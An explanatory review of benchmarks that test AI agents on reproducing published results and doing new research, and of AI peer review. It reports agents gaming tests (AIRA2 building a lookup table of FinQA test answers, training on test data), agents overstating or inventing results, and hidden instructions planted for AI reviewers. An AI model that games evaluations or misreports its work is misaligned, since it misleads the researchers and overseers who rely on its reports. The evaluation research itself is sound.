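Salunkhe and colleagues fixed one target per paper before any agent started. They chose the experiment that needs the least computing but still supports the paper's central claim. For example, the target for a paper presenting a method to adapt models that link images and text is 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. Each paper also has a computing limit of up to 96 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

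An agent can copy the target number from the paper, so its final report is weak evidence that it reproduced the result. The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, treats the report as unverified claims. It traces each number to the program that produced it, checks that the agent ran the right experiment, and recalculates results from the saved outputs where necessary. It gives a score from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. A serious violation, such as copying a number from the paper, sets the score to zero.

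The table gives the best agent in each tier. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Tier | Best agent | Papers reproduced | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 | 41% | 26% to 58% |
| Retrain | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 | 27% | 15% to 44% |
| Reimplement | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 | 15% | 7% to 31% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook method when the sample is small. For a success rate p in n attempts, it gives

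(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 14 successes in 34 attempts,

(0.412 + 0.056 ± 1.96 × 0.089) / 1.113 ≈ 0.26 to 0.58.

On a similar set of papers, the same agent might reproduce anywhere from a quarter to more than half. The interval doesn't account for mistakes by the judge, or for the agent in the table being chosen as the best of four after the results were known.

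A bigger limitation is that Salunkhe and colleagues tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, leaving out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Each agent tried each paper once, so nobody knows how many failures a second attempt would have fixed. The 41% comes from one inexpensive model in a simple harness, and the strongest agents of late 2026 would probably do better. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that researchers learn most from a failure when they repeat the test as new models arrive. RECLAIM should make this easier because it is designed so that others can rebuild it every year from new papers.

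Missing code also does not fully explain DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 41% (14 of 34 papers) to 15% (four papers) in the Reimplement tier. Each paper's authors chose what to release, so the tiers contain different papers, and those without code may be harder for other reasons. The fall is too large to be likely by chance, but the model's drop from the Run tier to the Retrain tier could be due to chance.

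### Why the RECLAIM agents failed

The agents rarely failed for lack of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents made 48 attempts, used about 6% of the time available and reproduced one result.

The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. In another 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file, such as a model trained with different settings. The two strongest agents made this last mistake at least as often as the two weakest. For seven papers, a released description or settings file that disagreed with the paper contributed to the mistake.

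In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment properly but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they can't tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the original paper caused the mismatch.

The agents were poor judges of their own work. They reported 128 successful reproductions, but the LLM judge counted 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 against the judge's 10, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported too few, 19 against the judge's 27. Nadgir and colleagues also found agents underconfident on CORE-Bench, where they succeeded in 93% of repeated runs but gave their answers an average confidence of 32%. The agents' confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

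### Replica: one figure in an hour

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks for both training and testing agents. The tasks are drawn from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. Each task is a paper with one results figure removed, and the agent has 60 minutes and a one-seventh share of an H200 graphics processor to produce it. Many of the original experiments needed far more than this, so the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim.

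They used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday decides what to do and delegates the coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. An LLM judge preferred Faraday's work to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks similar to its training tasks, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. Each agent tried each task eight times, so the averages are steadier than those from RECLAIM's single attempts.

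The comparison favours Faraday in one respect, because the judge in the tests was of the same kind as the judge whose scores Faraday had been trained to maximise. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had a similar problem, since it measured the approval that the model had been trained to win. Hiding the rubrics from Faraday during training reduces the risk of bias. Human experts also ranked Faraday's work higher, but the reported result covers only attempts where the judge already favoured Faraday, so it does not show how often experts would have preferred Faraday's work when the judge did not.

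### ReplicatorBench: testing a claim on new data

All these benchmarks ask for a result that the original paper already reported, even where they call the task replication. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests replication in the stricter sense, with new data. It uses 39 claims from economics, psychology, political science and related fields that human teams had already tried to replicate. The teams had registered their criteria in advance, usually that the effect should be statistically significant and in the same direction as before. The new data met the criteria for 20 of the 39 claims, so an agent that always answers "it replicates" would be right only about half the time.

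The agent first extracts the details of the original study and searches the web for suitable new data. It then receives the data the human team used, so that a failed search does not ruin the later stages. It writes a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim meets the criteria.

GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims, o3 on 26 and GPT-5-mini on 19. Finding data was the weakest step. Of the 19 studies with data on the web, GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 and all the required sources for three. These models date from 2025, and later ones may search better.

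The LLM judge gave o3 95 out of 100 for running the analysis, but a third of o3's conclusions were wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues had agents translate the original code into Python, the programs crashed less often but sometimes gave different numbers, which led to wrong conclusions.

The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announces a companion benchmark on robustness. It will test whether agents can handle the choices that arise when several reasonable analyses of the same data lead to different conclusions.

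### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

In summer 2026, Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce the papers accepted for ICML 2026. Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required a logbook with a page for each claim and all the scripts, logs and outputs. Agents had to label small-scale tests as "toy" and could not present them as full reproductions.

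Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was contested or marked as falsified. One team found a flaw in a theorem, and several authors confirmed problems and began corrections.

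Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single logbook is weak evidence. Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers told the LLM judge not to trust an agent's assessment of its own work, and that they rechecked every claimed falsification themselves. Some of these claims turned out to be wrong.

"Falsified" could also have a narrow meaning. One entry, *Falsification logbook*, gives this verdict on all six claims of a paper about reasoning in language models, after a few seconds of arithmetic and without running a model. For example, the paper reported a drop of 45%, while the entry calculates 35% from the paper's own data. If the arithmetic is right, the paper needs a correction, but its data still show a drop.

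### How the grading goes wrong

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Working code and data | An answer key with a numerical tolerance |
| RECLAIM | The paper and whatever its authors released | An LLM judge that examines logs and outputs |
| PaperBench | The paper, without its code | An LLM judge and a rubric written with the authors |
| Replica | The paper, without one figure | An LLM judge and a rubric written by another model |
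| ReplicatorBench | The paper, a claim and, after a search, new data | The human team's verdict; an LLM judge scores the steps |
| ICML challenge | The paper and any public code | An LLM judge; organisers recheck falsifications |

Numerical tolerances can be too wide or too narrow. CORE-Bench accepts an answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. With n earlier runs, their mean m and their standard deviation s, the range is

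m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where t depends on the number of runs and is 4.30 for three. Suppose three runs give accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%. The standard deviation is 1, and the range is 81 ± 5, so the benchmark would accept anything from 76% to 86%. An agent could use the wrong method and still pass. If all three runs give 81.04%, the range shrinks to that single value, and an agent that reports 81.0% fails. Nadgir and colleagues found grading errors in seven tasks, some of them caused by rounding, and widened the limits slightly.

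Rubrics allow partial credit, which is useful for comparing agents that rarely finish the task, but a good average can hide a fatal fault. Replica averages scores for five qualities: the look of the figure, support for the claim, the experiment, the use of computing time and scientific integrity. An agent that scores 0.9 on the first four and 0 for integrity would still get 0.72. RECLAIM avoids this by giving zero for serious violations.

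A rubric can also penalise a harmless difference in working style. In ReplicatorBench, GPT-5 scored lower than o3 for planning, partly because it left some of the work for the next stage, where it did as well as o3.

LLM judges make mistakes even with a good rubric. Three people graded RECLAIM's runs without seeing the judge's scores, one person per run, and the judge's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82. If the people accepted 73 runs, as the judge did, then both accepted about 60 of the same runs, and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. Starace and colleagues' judge had a similar F1 of 0.83, but on single rubric items. Those errors can partly cancel out when thousands of items are averaged, whereas one wrong verdict in RECLAIM changes the result for a whole paper.

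The judge's agreement with human graders is also limited evidence that its grades are correct, because both used the same rubric. Neither repeated the experiment, so convincing but false output files might have fooled both.

### Testing agents and checking papers

These benchmarks are used to measure agents' skill and to check papers, and the two uses need different papers. Developers measuring skill need results they know are reproducible, so that a failure counts against the agent. Once an agent's skill is known, its failure to reproduce a result counts against the paper. CORE-Bench was built to measure skill and contains only reproducible papers, so a high score does not show that an agent can recognise a paper that isn't reproducible. For this reason, ReplicatorBench includes claims that failed to replicate.

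In July 2026, SAI, a company that reviews research, used agents to check whether published results could be reproduced. It examined all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, under 1% of submissions. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in each of 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. Eight papers is under 9% of either total.

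Missing files, broken software and results that differed from the paper were common reasons for failure. Cost was another obstacle, with a full reproduction costing a median of about $8,900 and more than $100,000 for 17 papers. RECLAIM's attempts cost about $12 each, largely because its developers chose the cheapest experiment that supported each claim.

SAI's totals don't show how many of the failures were the agents' fault. Specific findings are easier to use. For example, one paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained. Anyone with the model file can check this, regardless of how well the agent runs experiments.

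In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an agent that looks for mismatches between a paper and its code. For 87 of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, the agent could retrieve the code, and it reported 609 discrepancies in those papers. Each finding points to a place in the paper and a place in the code. Eleven researchers examined 120 findings and judged 1.7% of them wrong and 10% either wrong or trivial. These figures measure only precision, so a paper with no findings could still have errors that the agent missed.

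Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers try to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, sometimes with Codex and sometimes without any AI. Sessions without AI took 2.1 times as long. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the three-hour limit and no session with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with Codex, the agent did everything after the initial setup. The five researchers also co-wrote the study and knew when they had help, which may have affected their pace. The study measured speed but did not establish whether the answers were right.

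### What a failed reproduction shows

An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is stronger evidence against the paper if the agent rarely fails on reproducible papers. Suppose that 80 of 100 papers are reproducible, and that the agent never reproduces the results of the other 20.

| | Agent that reproduces 40% of good papers | Agent that reproduces 95% of good papers |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers reproduced | 32 | 76 |
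| Good papers failed | 48 | 4 |
| Bad papers failed | 20 | 20 |
| Share of failures that are good papers | 71% | 17% |

Most papers that the weaker agent fails to reproduce are fine, while a failure by the stronger agent is a good reason to look closely at the paper, though still not proof of a problem. Human researchers also fail to reproduce papers. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes one researcher's attempts to reproduce 255 papers, of which 162 succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues add that the researcher did not use the authors' code. The 64% success rate is well above RECLAIM's 15% for papers without code, but the papers, the time available and the standard of success all differed.

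The reason a reproduction fails matters more than the fact that it failed. If files are missing or a link is dead, readers cannot use the authors' release to check the result. That is a fault in the release, but the result may still be correct. Four of the papers in SAI's audit relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. In Nadgir and colleagues' study, no attempt to reproduce an award-winning 2018 paper on defences against adversarial attacks produced any result. Getting eight-year-old code to run within three hours tests the software more than the paper's claim.

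If the code runs but gives a different number, the next step is to repeat the run with other random seeds and, if possible, on the authors' hardware. A small difference may be noise, and even a large one may come from a setting the paper left out. The authors can often settle this quickly. The case against the paper is strongest when the released files directly contradict it, as with the 6.31%, or when several independent teams get the same different result. Even then, an honest mistake is usually more likely than fraud.

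Replications use new data, so some of the 19 claims that failed in ReplicatorBench could still be true. A replication with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five, and an effect may exist in the original population but not in the new one. An agent that agrees with the human team about these claims has read the new data correctly, which is all the benchmark can test.

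## Benchmarks that test whether agents can do new research

New research, unlike a reproduction test, has no published result to compare with. Benchmark developers mostly get around this by setting tasks with known answers, challenging agents to beat a published score, hiding a finding to see whether agents rediscover it, or checking every file that a long piece of work should produce. None of these methods tests whether agents can choose a question worth studying. A few teams instead give agents an open question and have experts read the results.

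### Tasks with known answers: AstaBench

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 2,400 problems across 11 tests. The tests cover understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a small study from idea to report. A program checks the answers in some tests, and an LLM judge applies a rubric in others. One of the tests is a version of CORE-Bench Hard, so it may share some of the faults that Nadgir and colleagues found in that benchmark.

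An agent can win a comparison because it has a better search engine or a bigger budget. Bragg and colleagues therefore supply a standard search tool. It returns only papers published before a cutoff date, since a later paper might contain the answer. Their leaderboard shows whether each agent used the standard tools and whether its code and model are open. It also calculates costs from a fixed price list, so a price cut cannot make a later agent look more efficient. Cost matters because running an agent several times and taking the majority answer can raise its score without improving the agent.

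Claude Opus 4.7 came first in the April results from Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), scoring 58.0% at $3.54 per problem. GPT-5.5 scored 52.9% at $1.61. Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.6, by 2.7 points but cost about 62% more per problem. A laboratory with thousands of routine questions might reasonably choose GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 because they are cheaper.

Agents rarely finish a whole study, which the overall score doesn't show. In 2025, the best agents completed up to about 70% of the steps in the end-to-end tasks. If each step of a ten-step study succeeded independently 70% of the time, all ten would succeed in about 3% of attempts (0.7¹⁰). Opus 4.7 led this category in April, but the judge was also a Claude model. Ai2 had switched to this judge after the previous one was retired by its provider. The new judge was stricter about invented results and placeholder code, so Ai2 rescored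 the older agents to keep the comparison fair.

*ScienceAgentBench* is a smaller test of data analysis, with 102 tasks from 44 published papers. Nine doctoral students and professors checked the tasks.

### Beating a published score: MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench

MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested a Meta system of that name on 30 of them. Their main measure is the percentile rank the agent would have had among the human entries:

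P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100,

where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank. The table compares AIRA2 with CobraAgent, its strongest competitor on this measure. Both used Gemini 3.1 models.

| System and running time | Processor-hours per task | Percentile rank | Any medal | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2, 3 hours | 24 | 71.7 | 54.4% | 28.9% |
| AIRA2, 24 hours | 192 | 81.5 | 72.2% | 41.1% |
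| CobraAgent, 24 hours | 24 | 72.7 | 78.9% | 16.7% |

AIRA2 has a higher percentile rank than CobraAgent after a day, but it used eight GPUs to CobraAgent's one. With equal GPU time, their ranks are about the same. CobraAgent won medals more often, although AIRA2 won far more golds.

In AIRA2, a separate program scores the agents' work using answers that the agents cannot see. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let agents measure their own progress, in a version with an older Gemini model, the percentile rank after a day fell from 71.8 to 56.8, and two more days brought no improvement. They attribute this mainly to noise, because a lucky split of the data or a bug in the scoring code can make a poor program look like the best one.

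AIRS-Bench has 20 machine learning tasks from recent papers, each with a dataset, a metric and a published score to beat. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent gets no starting code and has 24 hours on one H200 processor. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave AIRA2 eight H200s for about 72 hours, which is about 24 times as much processor time. AIRA2 beat the published score on 11 tasks, but when the researchers read the code of all its solutions, they found that only six of those wins were clean.

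The worst case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the original dataset, built a table that matched the test questions to their answers, and scored a perfect 1.0 against the published 0.78. On another language task, it trained on data that included the test set. On a programming task, it chose a model that had probably seen the test problems during its own training. The other two wins relied on models that others had already trained for almost the same task. Using those models would be sensible if the goal were a working program, but it is weak evidence of the agent's ability to develop a better method.

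The six clean wins improved on the published scores by 6% to 29%. Four were in predicting molecular properties and one was in forecasting ride-sharing demand. The gains came mostly from known techniques, such as averaging several models, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not present them as fundamental advances.

### Rediscovering a hidden finding: FIRE-Bench

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the question behind a published study but withholds the study's design and conclusion. The agent has to design an experiment, run it and reach the same conclusion. One question is how a language model's accuracy depends on the position of the relevant information in a long text. The original study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the study's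 conclusion into single claims and compares them to calculate an F1 score.

The main set has 30 questions, all about the behaviour of language models. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average F1, 46.7 out of 100, followed by Codex with GPT-5 at 41.9. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so they are a poor guide to current agents.

Results varied widely between runs. On one question, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three attempts with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two perfect runs and one complete failure would give those figures, so a single run would have been very misleading.

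Agents did worst when the experiment needed a careful control. One study tested whether a patient's race changes a model's medical predictions. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single race label and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, and none scored above 34.2.

An agent may also lose points for a true finding that the original authors missed, but this seems uncommon. Only 5% to 11% of the claims marked wrong were plausible alternatives. Most contradicted the published finding or did not address the question.

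The original papers might have been in the training data of the agents' models. Wang and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty from before and after two models' training cutoffs and found that agents did not do consistently better on the older questions. Some of the groups contained only one or two questions, so this is weak evidence that memorization did not affect the results.

### Completing a whole workflow: FrontierChallenge

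*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) specifies the question, the data and the files the agent must deliver. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a gap. It must measure the gap in each image, compare two groups of cells, and submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. Each submission gets a score from 0 to 100 and needs at least 99.9 to pass.

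Twelve models attempted 97 tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and related fields. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code did best. Each passed 20 tasks (20.6%), with average scores of 87.9 and 86.6. Most submissions were therefore nearly complete but missing something a user might not notice.

Some of these failures may come from the grading. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, assesses each item that a program cannot check three times. If there were 20 such items and the judge wrongly marked down a correct one 1% of the time, with independent mistakes, a flawless submission would pass all 60 judgments only about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). In the three fields where no system passed more than 9% of tasks, the judge found fault with 85% to 97% of failed submissions, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry, where the best system passed 60%. This does not show that the judge was wrong,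 because the tasks also differ between fields, but people should check a sample of the near misses.

Each system attempted each task once, and the judge is the same model as one of the two winners. Apodex, the company that created the benchmark, also entered its own model, which passed at most 12.4% of the tasks.

### Open questions graded by experts

In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions of two unpublished papers, so the answers could not be online or in the model's training data. The papers' authors graded the results as they would conference submissions.

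The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, and that the agents did the engineering well. But when early tests failed, the agents moved to less ambitious questions and never started again with a new approach. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later raised, and none of the fifteen rounds of self-review ended in acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 for model calls unspent. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw many of the same failures, but this agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

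Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To guard against hindsight bias, they collected predictions from 12 colleagues beforehand. The median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept". Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but they did not.

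The team calls this an open-world evaluation, meaning a long, realistic task that people judge in depth. In an earlier evaluation of this kind, a similar agent with Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own. The contrast suggests that these agents are better at building something to a specification than at deciding what is worth finding out.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's results seem to contradict this, since they found no major error in the output they checked from their agent swarms. But their agents could choose any problem within a broad scope, mostly in theoretical fields where a proof assistant can check some of the results, and nobody has yet judged the whole output by the standards of a good journal. The two trials therefore measured different things, and both results could be correct.

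### Discovering the rules of an invented world

Unpublished papers with willing authors are hard to find. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, uses invented science instead of unpublished papers. Rowstron and Chadha also published nearly the same text under the title *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, so the two papers count as one study.

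The benchmark has five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five rules, which differ from those on Earth. An agent called Albert experiments with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours and then submits a theory. Language models count the correct rules in the theory, and people have checked many of the counts.

Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it identified every relationship with Gemini 3.5 Flash and all but one with GPT-5.5. In each of the other three worlds, it found at most three rules with either model. These results are good evidence that language models can work out rules from experiments, not only recall them, at least in small worlds designed to be solvable.

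The scoring is generous. Each model gets three attempts per world, and only the best one counts. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule in one attempt has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of doing so at least once in three. A laboratory that runs the system once would have only the 30% chance. Wrong rules also don't lower the score, so an agent that submits three correct rules and two false ones scores the same as an agent that submits only the three correct ones.

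### What a high score leaves unsettled

A high score may partly reflect memorization. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues cannot tell how much of AIRA2's success on MLE-bench came from solutions in its models' training data. Cutoff dates and secret rules reduce this problem. SciConBench, which tests whether agents can draw the same conclusions from the literature as experts, adds new questions every month and uses a "clean-room" harness to block agents' access to the known answers. The best agent tested had an F1 of only 0.337 when the benchmark was introduced. Su and colleagues have kept another 203 tasks private. These will become more useful as the 97 public ones enter training data.

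As on CORE-Bench, the score depends on the harness. On BiomniBench-DA, a test of biomedical data analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.9 in a standard harness and 73.3 in Claude Code, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated*. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was only 3.8 points. A developer can therefore gain more by adjusting the harness to one benchmark than by switching to a newer model, but the gain may disappear on other work.

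In a second test at ARIA, Albert had to find a good mixture of 40 ingredients, with a charge for each experiment after the first 15. Letting it write code did not reliably improve its results. With code, Gemini 3.1 found better materials on average than GPT-5.4, but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. In a real laboratory, the extra experiments could cost more than the better material is worth.

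An agent can reach a correct answer by unsound steps. Ríos-García and colleagues found this when agents ignored their own evidence. BiomniBench-DA therefore grades the whole log of a run, including the choice of method and the statistics. Even the best systems lost most of their points on choice of method, biological interpretation and scientific reasoning.

### Reading the logs of benchmark runs

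The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run at Princeton University, hosts ScienceAgentBench and other agent tests. It marks a result as verified only if the HAL team has reproduced it. Bragg and colleagues note that it is also one of the few leaderboards that record cost. But a rerun may not reveal that an agent looked up the answers, so someone also has to read the logs and code.

In the AIRS-Bench audit, this reading lowered the main result, the share of tasks on which AIRA2 had fairly beaten the published score, from 55% to 30%. Reading can also raise a score, as it did when people corrected the grading errors in CORE-Bench.

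Logs can reveal faults in the test itself. In ARIA's early runs, some agents searched shared folders for logs of previous attempts and tried to use the findings. Rowstron and Chadha do not call this cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence, but the runs were no longer independent, so they now isolate each run.

For FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues had a language model read each run's log alongside the original paper and trace every wrong or missing claim to the planning, the code, the running of the experiment or the conclusion. They reviewed the model's labels. Most errors began in the planning or the conclusion, so better coding alone would not have raised the scores much.

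In the FrontierChallenge logs, an agent's own report was a poor guide to whether it had succeeded. Of 970 runs in Claude Code, 849 failed, and 641 of those ended with a message suggesting the work was complete. About 109 of the 121 successful runs ended the same way. Runs that ended with such a message therefore passed about 14.5% of the time, barely more than the 12.5% for all runs. Tool errors were also a poor sign of failure. At least one occurred in 94% of successful runs and 81% of failed ones, since a good agent often meets an error and fixes it.

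Kirgis and colleagues found five cases, visible only in the log, in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The lead agent caught all five, so none reached the final papers. A laboratory that plans to use the helpers without a second check would need to know about these cases.

Logs can show that an agent downloaded test data, as in the DiscoveryAgent and Kosmos runs, but not what its model memorised in training. This is why the AIRS-Bench audit could not confirm the suspicion that the programming model had already been exposed to the test problems.

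### Choosing a test

Letting a system work unsupervised requires much more evidence than choosing it as a tool. If a system completes n independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Even a perfect score on the 97 FrontierChallenge tasks would not rule out a failure rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 successes in a row on tasks similar to those the system will do in practice.

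| Purpose | Suitable tests | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | The AstaBench category closest to the work, then a few of the laboratory's own solved problems | Scores by category, cost per problem, and the exact model and harness |
| Comparing systems | The same unseen tasks, tools and budget for every system, with several runs each | Every run, including failures; the submitted code; logs; processor time and model costs |
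| Approving unsupervised use | Many complete workflows with a strict pass rule, and an open-ended trial in the same field that experts grade | Full traces, every human intervention, and logs that the agent cannot alter |
| Checking one study | An audit of its claims and a reproduction of its main result; a benchmark score is not enough | The study's own data, code and trace, with links from claims to evidence |

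## Peer review as a test of papers written by AI

Few developers can find experts with unpublished papers on the same questions, as Kirgis and colleagues did. Conference peer review is easier to arrange, doesn't need an answer key, and is the same test that human authors have to pass. But reviewers often see only the manuscript, so a good score may reflect the writing more than the research.

### How acceptance became the headline test

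The best-known case is a paper by The AI Scientist-v2 that was accepted at an ICLR workshop. The workshop received 43 submissions, including three from the system. Reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated and could opt out of reviewing them, but did not know which ones. The accepted paper's average score of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45%. Nature published research by Lu and colleagues on The AI Scientist in March 2026. The Vector Institute, a Canadian partner, highlighted the workshop acceptance as the first for a fully AI-authored paper.

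The bar for acceptance was fairly low. Yamada and colleagues note that workshops typically accept 60% to 80% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at leading machine learning conferences. If three papers each have an independent 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 97% (1 − 0.3³). The team judged none of the three papers good enough for a main conference.

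The workshop reviewers sensibly asked for a better explanation of why the training penalty should work, and for tests on other tasks and types of network. The research team, which had the code, found the overlap between training and test data. It also found mistakes that a careful reader could have seen, such as a figure in which one network clearly beat another, contrary to the text. The team's summary of the reviews mentions none of these problems.

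Acceptance also does not show how much people helped the AI. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the paper on The AI Scientist, says it is hard to tell how often people intervened in the work of two other systems, Carl and Zochi, because neither is openly available.

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first open conference with AI as both primary authors and reviewers, according to its *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025) reports that it covered economics, psychology and biology as well as computer science. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers wanted to study agents in both roles. Trehan and Chopra completed one paper in four attempts, and the conference accepted it.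 A list of accepted papers leaves out the failed attempts, so it is a poor guide to how often a system succeeds.

### Scores that depend on the judge

To evaluate Agent Laboratory, Schmidgall and colleagues had ten doctoral students each review three of 15 papers written by the system. The students' scores averaged 3.8 out of 10, far below the average of about 5.9 for accepted NeurIPS papers. An LLM reviewer's scores averaged 6.1, slightly above the NeurIPS average.

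The students also rated the papers written with o1-preview highest and those written with GPT-4o lowest, while the LLM reviewer ranked the models in the opposite order. With only five papers per model, these rankings could be due to chance. The gap in the overall scores is less likely to be due to chance. One likely cause is that Agent Laboratory revises its drafts to score higher with a similar LLM reviewer.

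Changing the LLM judge can affect the result as much as replacing it with a person. Tang and colleagues compared AI-Researcher's papers with 22 published human papers on the same topics. Each judge compared every pair 16 times, on a scale from −3 (the AI paper is much worse) to 3 (much better). An AI paper counted as "comparable" if it scored at least −1, even though that score could mean it was somewhat worse than the human paper.

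| Judge | Average rating | Papers rated comparable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.53 | 81.82% |
| o1-mini | −1.09 | 54.55% |
| o3-mini | −1.51 | 13.64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 | 13.64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −1.70 | 22.73% |

All five judges rated the AI papers below the human ones on average. GPT-4o and o3-mini differed by only about one point, but the cutoff lay between their averages, so six times as many papers counted as comparable under one judge as under the other. The paper's text instead gives a range of 15.79% to 78.95%, which fits 19 papers but not 22 and so probably comes from an earlier count.

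Tang and colleagues showed GPT-4o and o3-mini 32 pairs of human-written ICLR submissions, each with one accepted and one rejected paper. GPT-4o preferred the accepted paper in 26 pairs and o3-mini in 29. But ranking human papers well is weak evidence that a judge can tell how good an AI paper is.

Results from *MLR-Bench* (2025) suggest that LLM judges disagree more about soundness than about novelty or clarity. Two judges scored papers that a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced from start to finish. Their average scores were similar for novelty (6.8 and 6.7) and clarity (7.0 and 7.8), but for soundness one averaged 2.0 and the other 4.7.

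Newer AI judges still disagree with one another. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude to review 75 papers from five AI systems. GPT-5.4's scores correlated only weakly with the other two judges' scores (about 0.32), although all three ranked FARS first. FARS may have had an advantage, because all five systems worked from research proposals published by FARS's developer.

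Authors can also exploit AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which rewording a paper without changing its content altered its scores, and another in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers fabricated to fool them. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, points to cases where published figures contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

### ResearchArena: reviewing with and without the files

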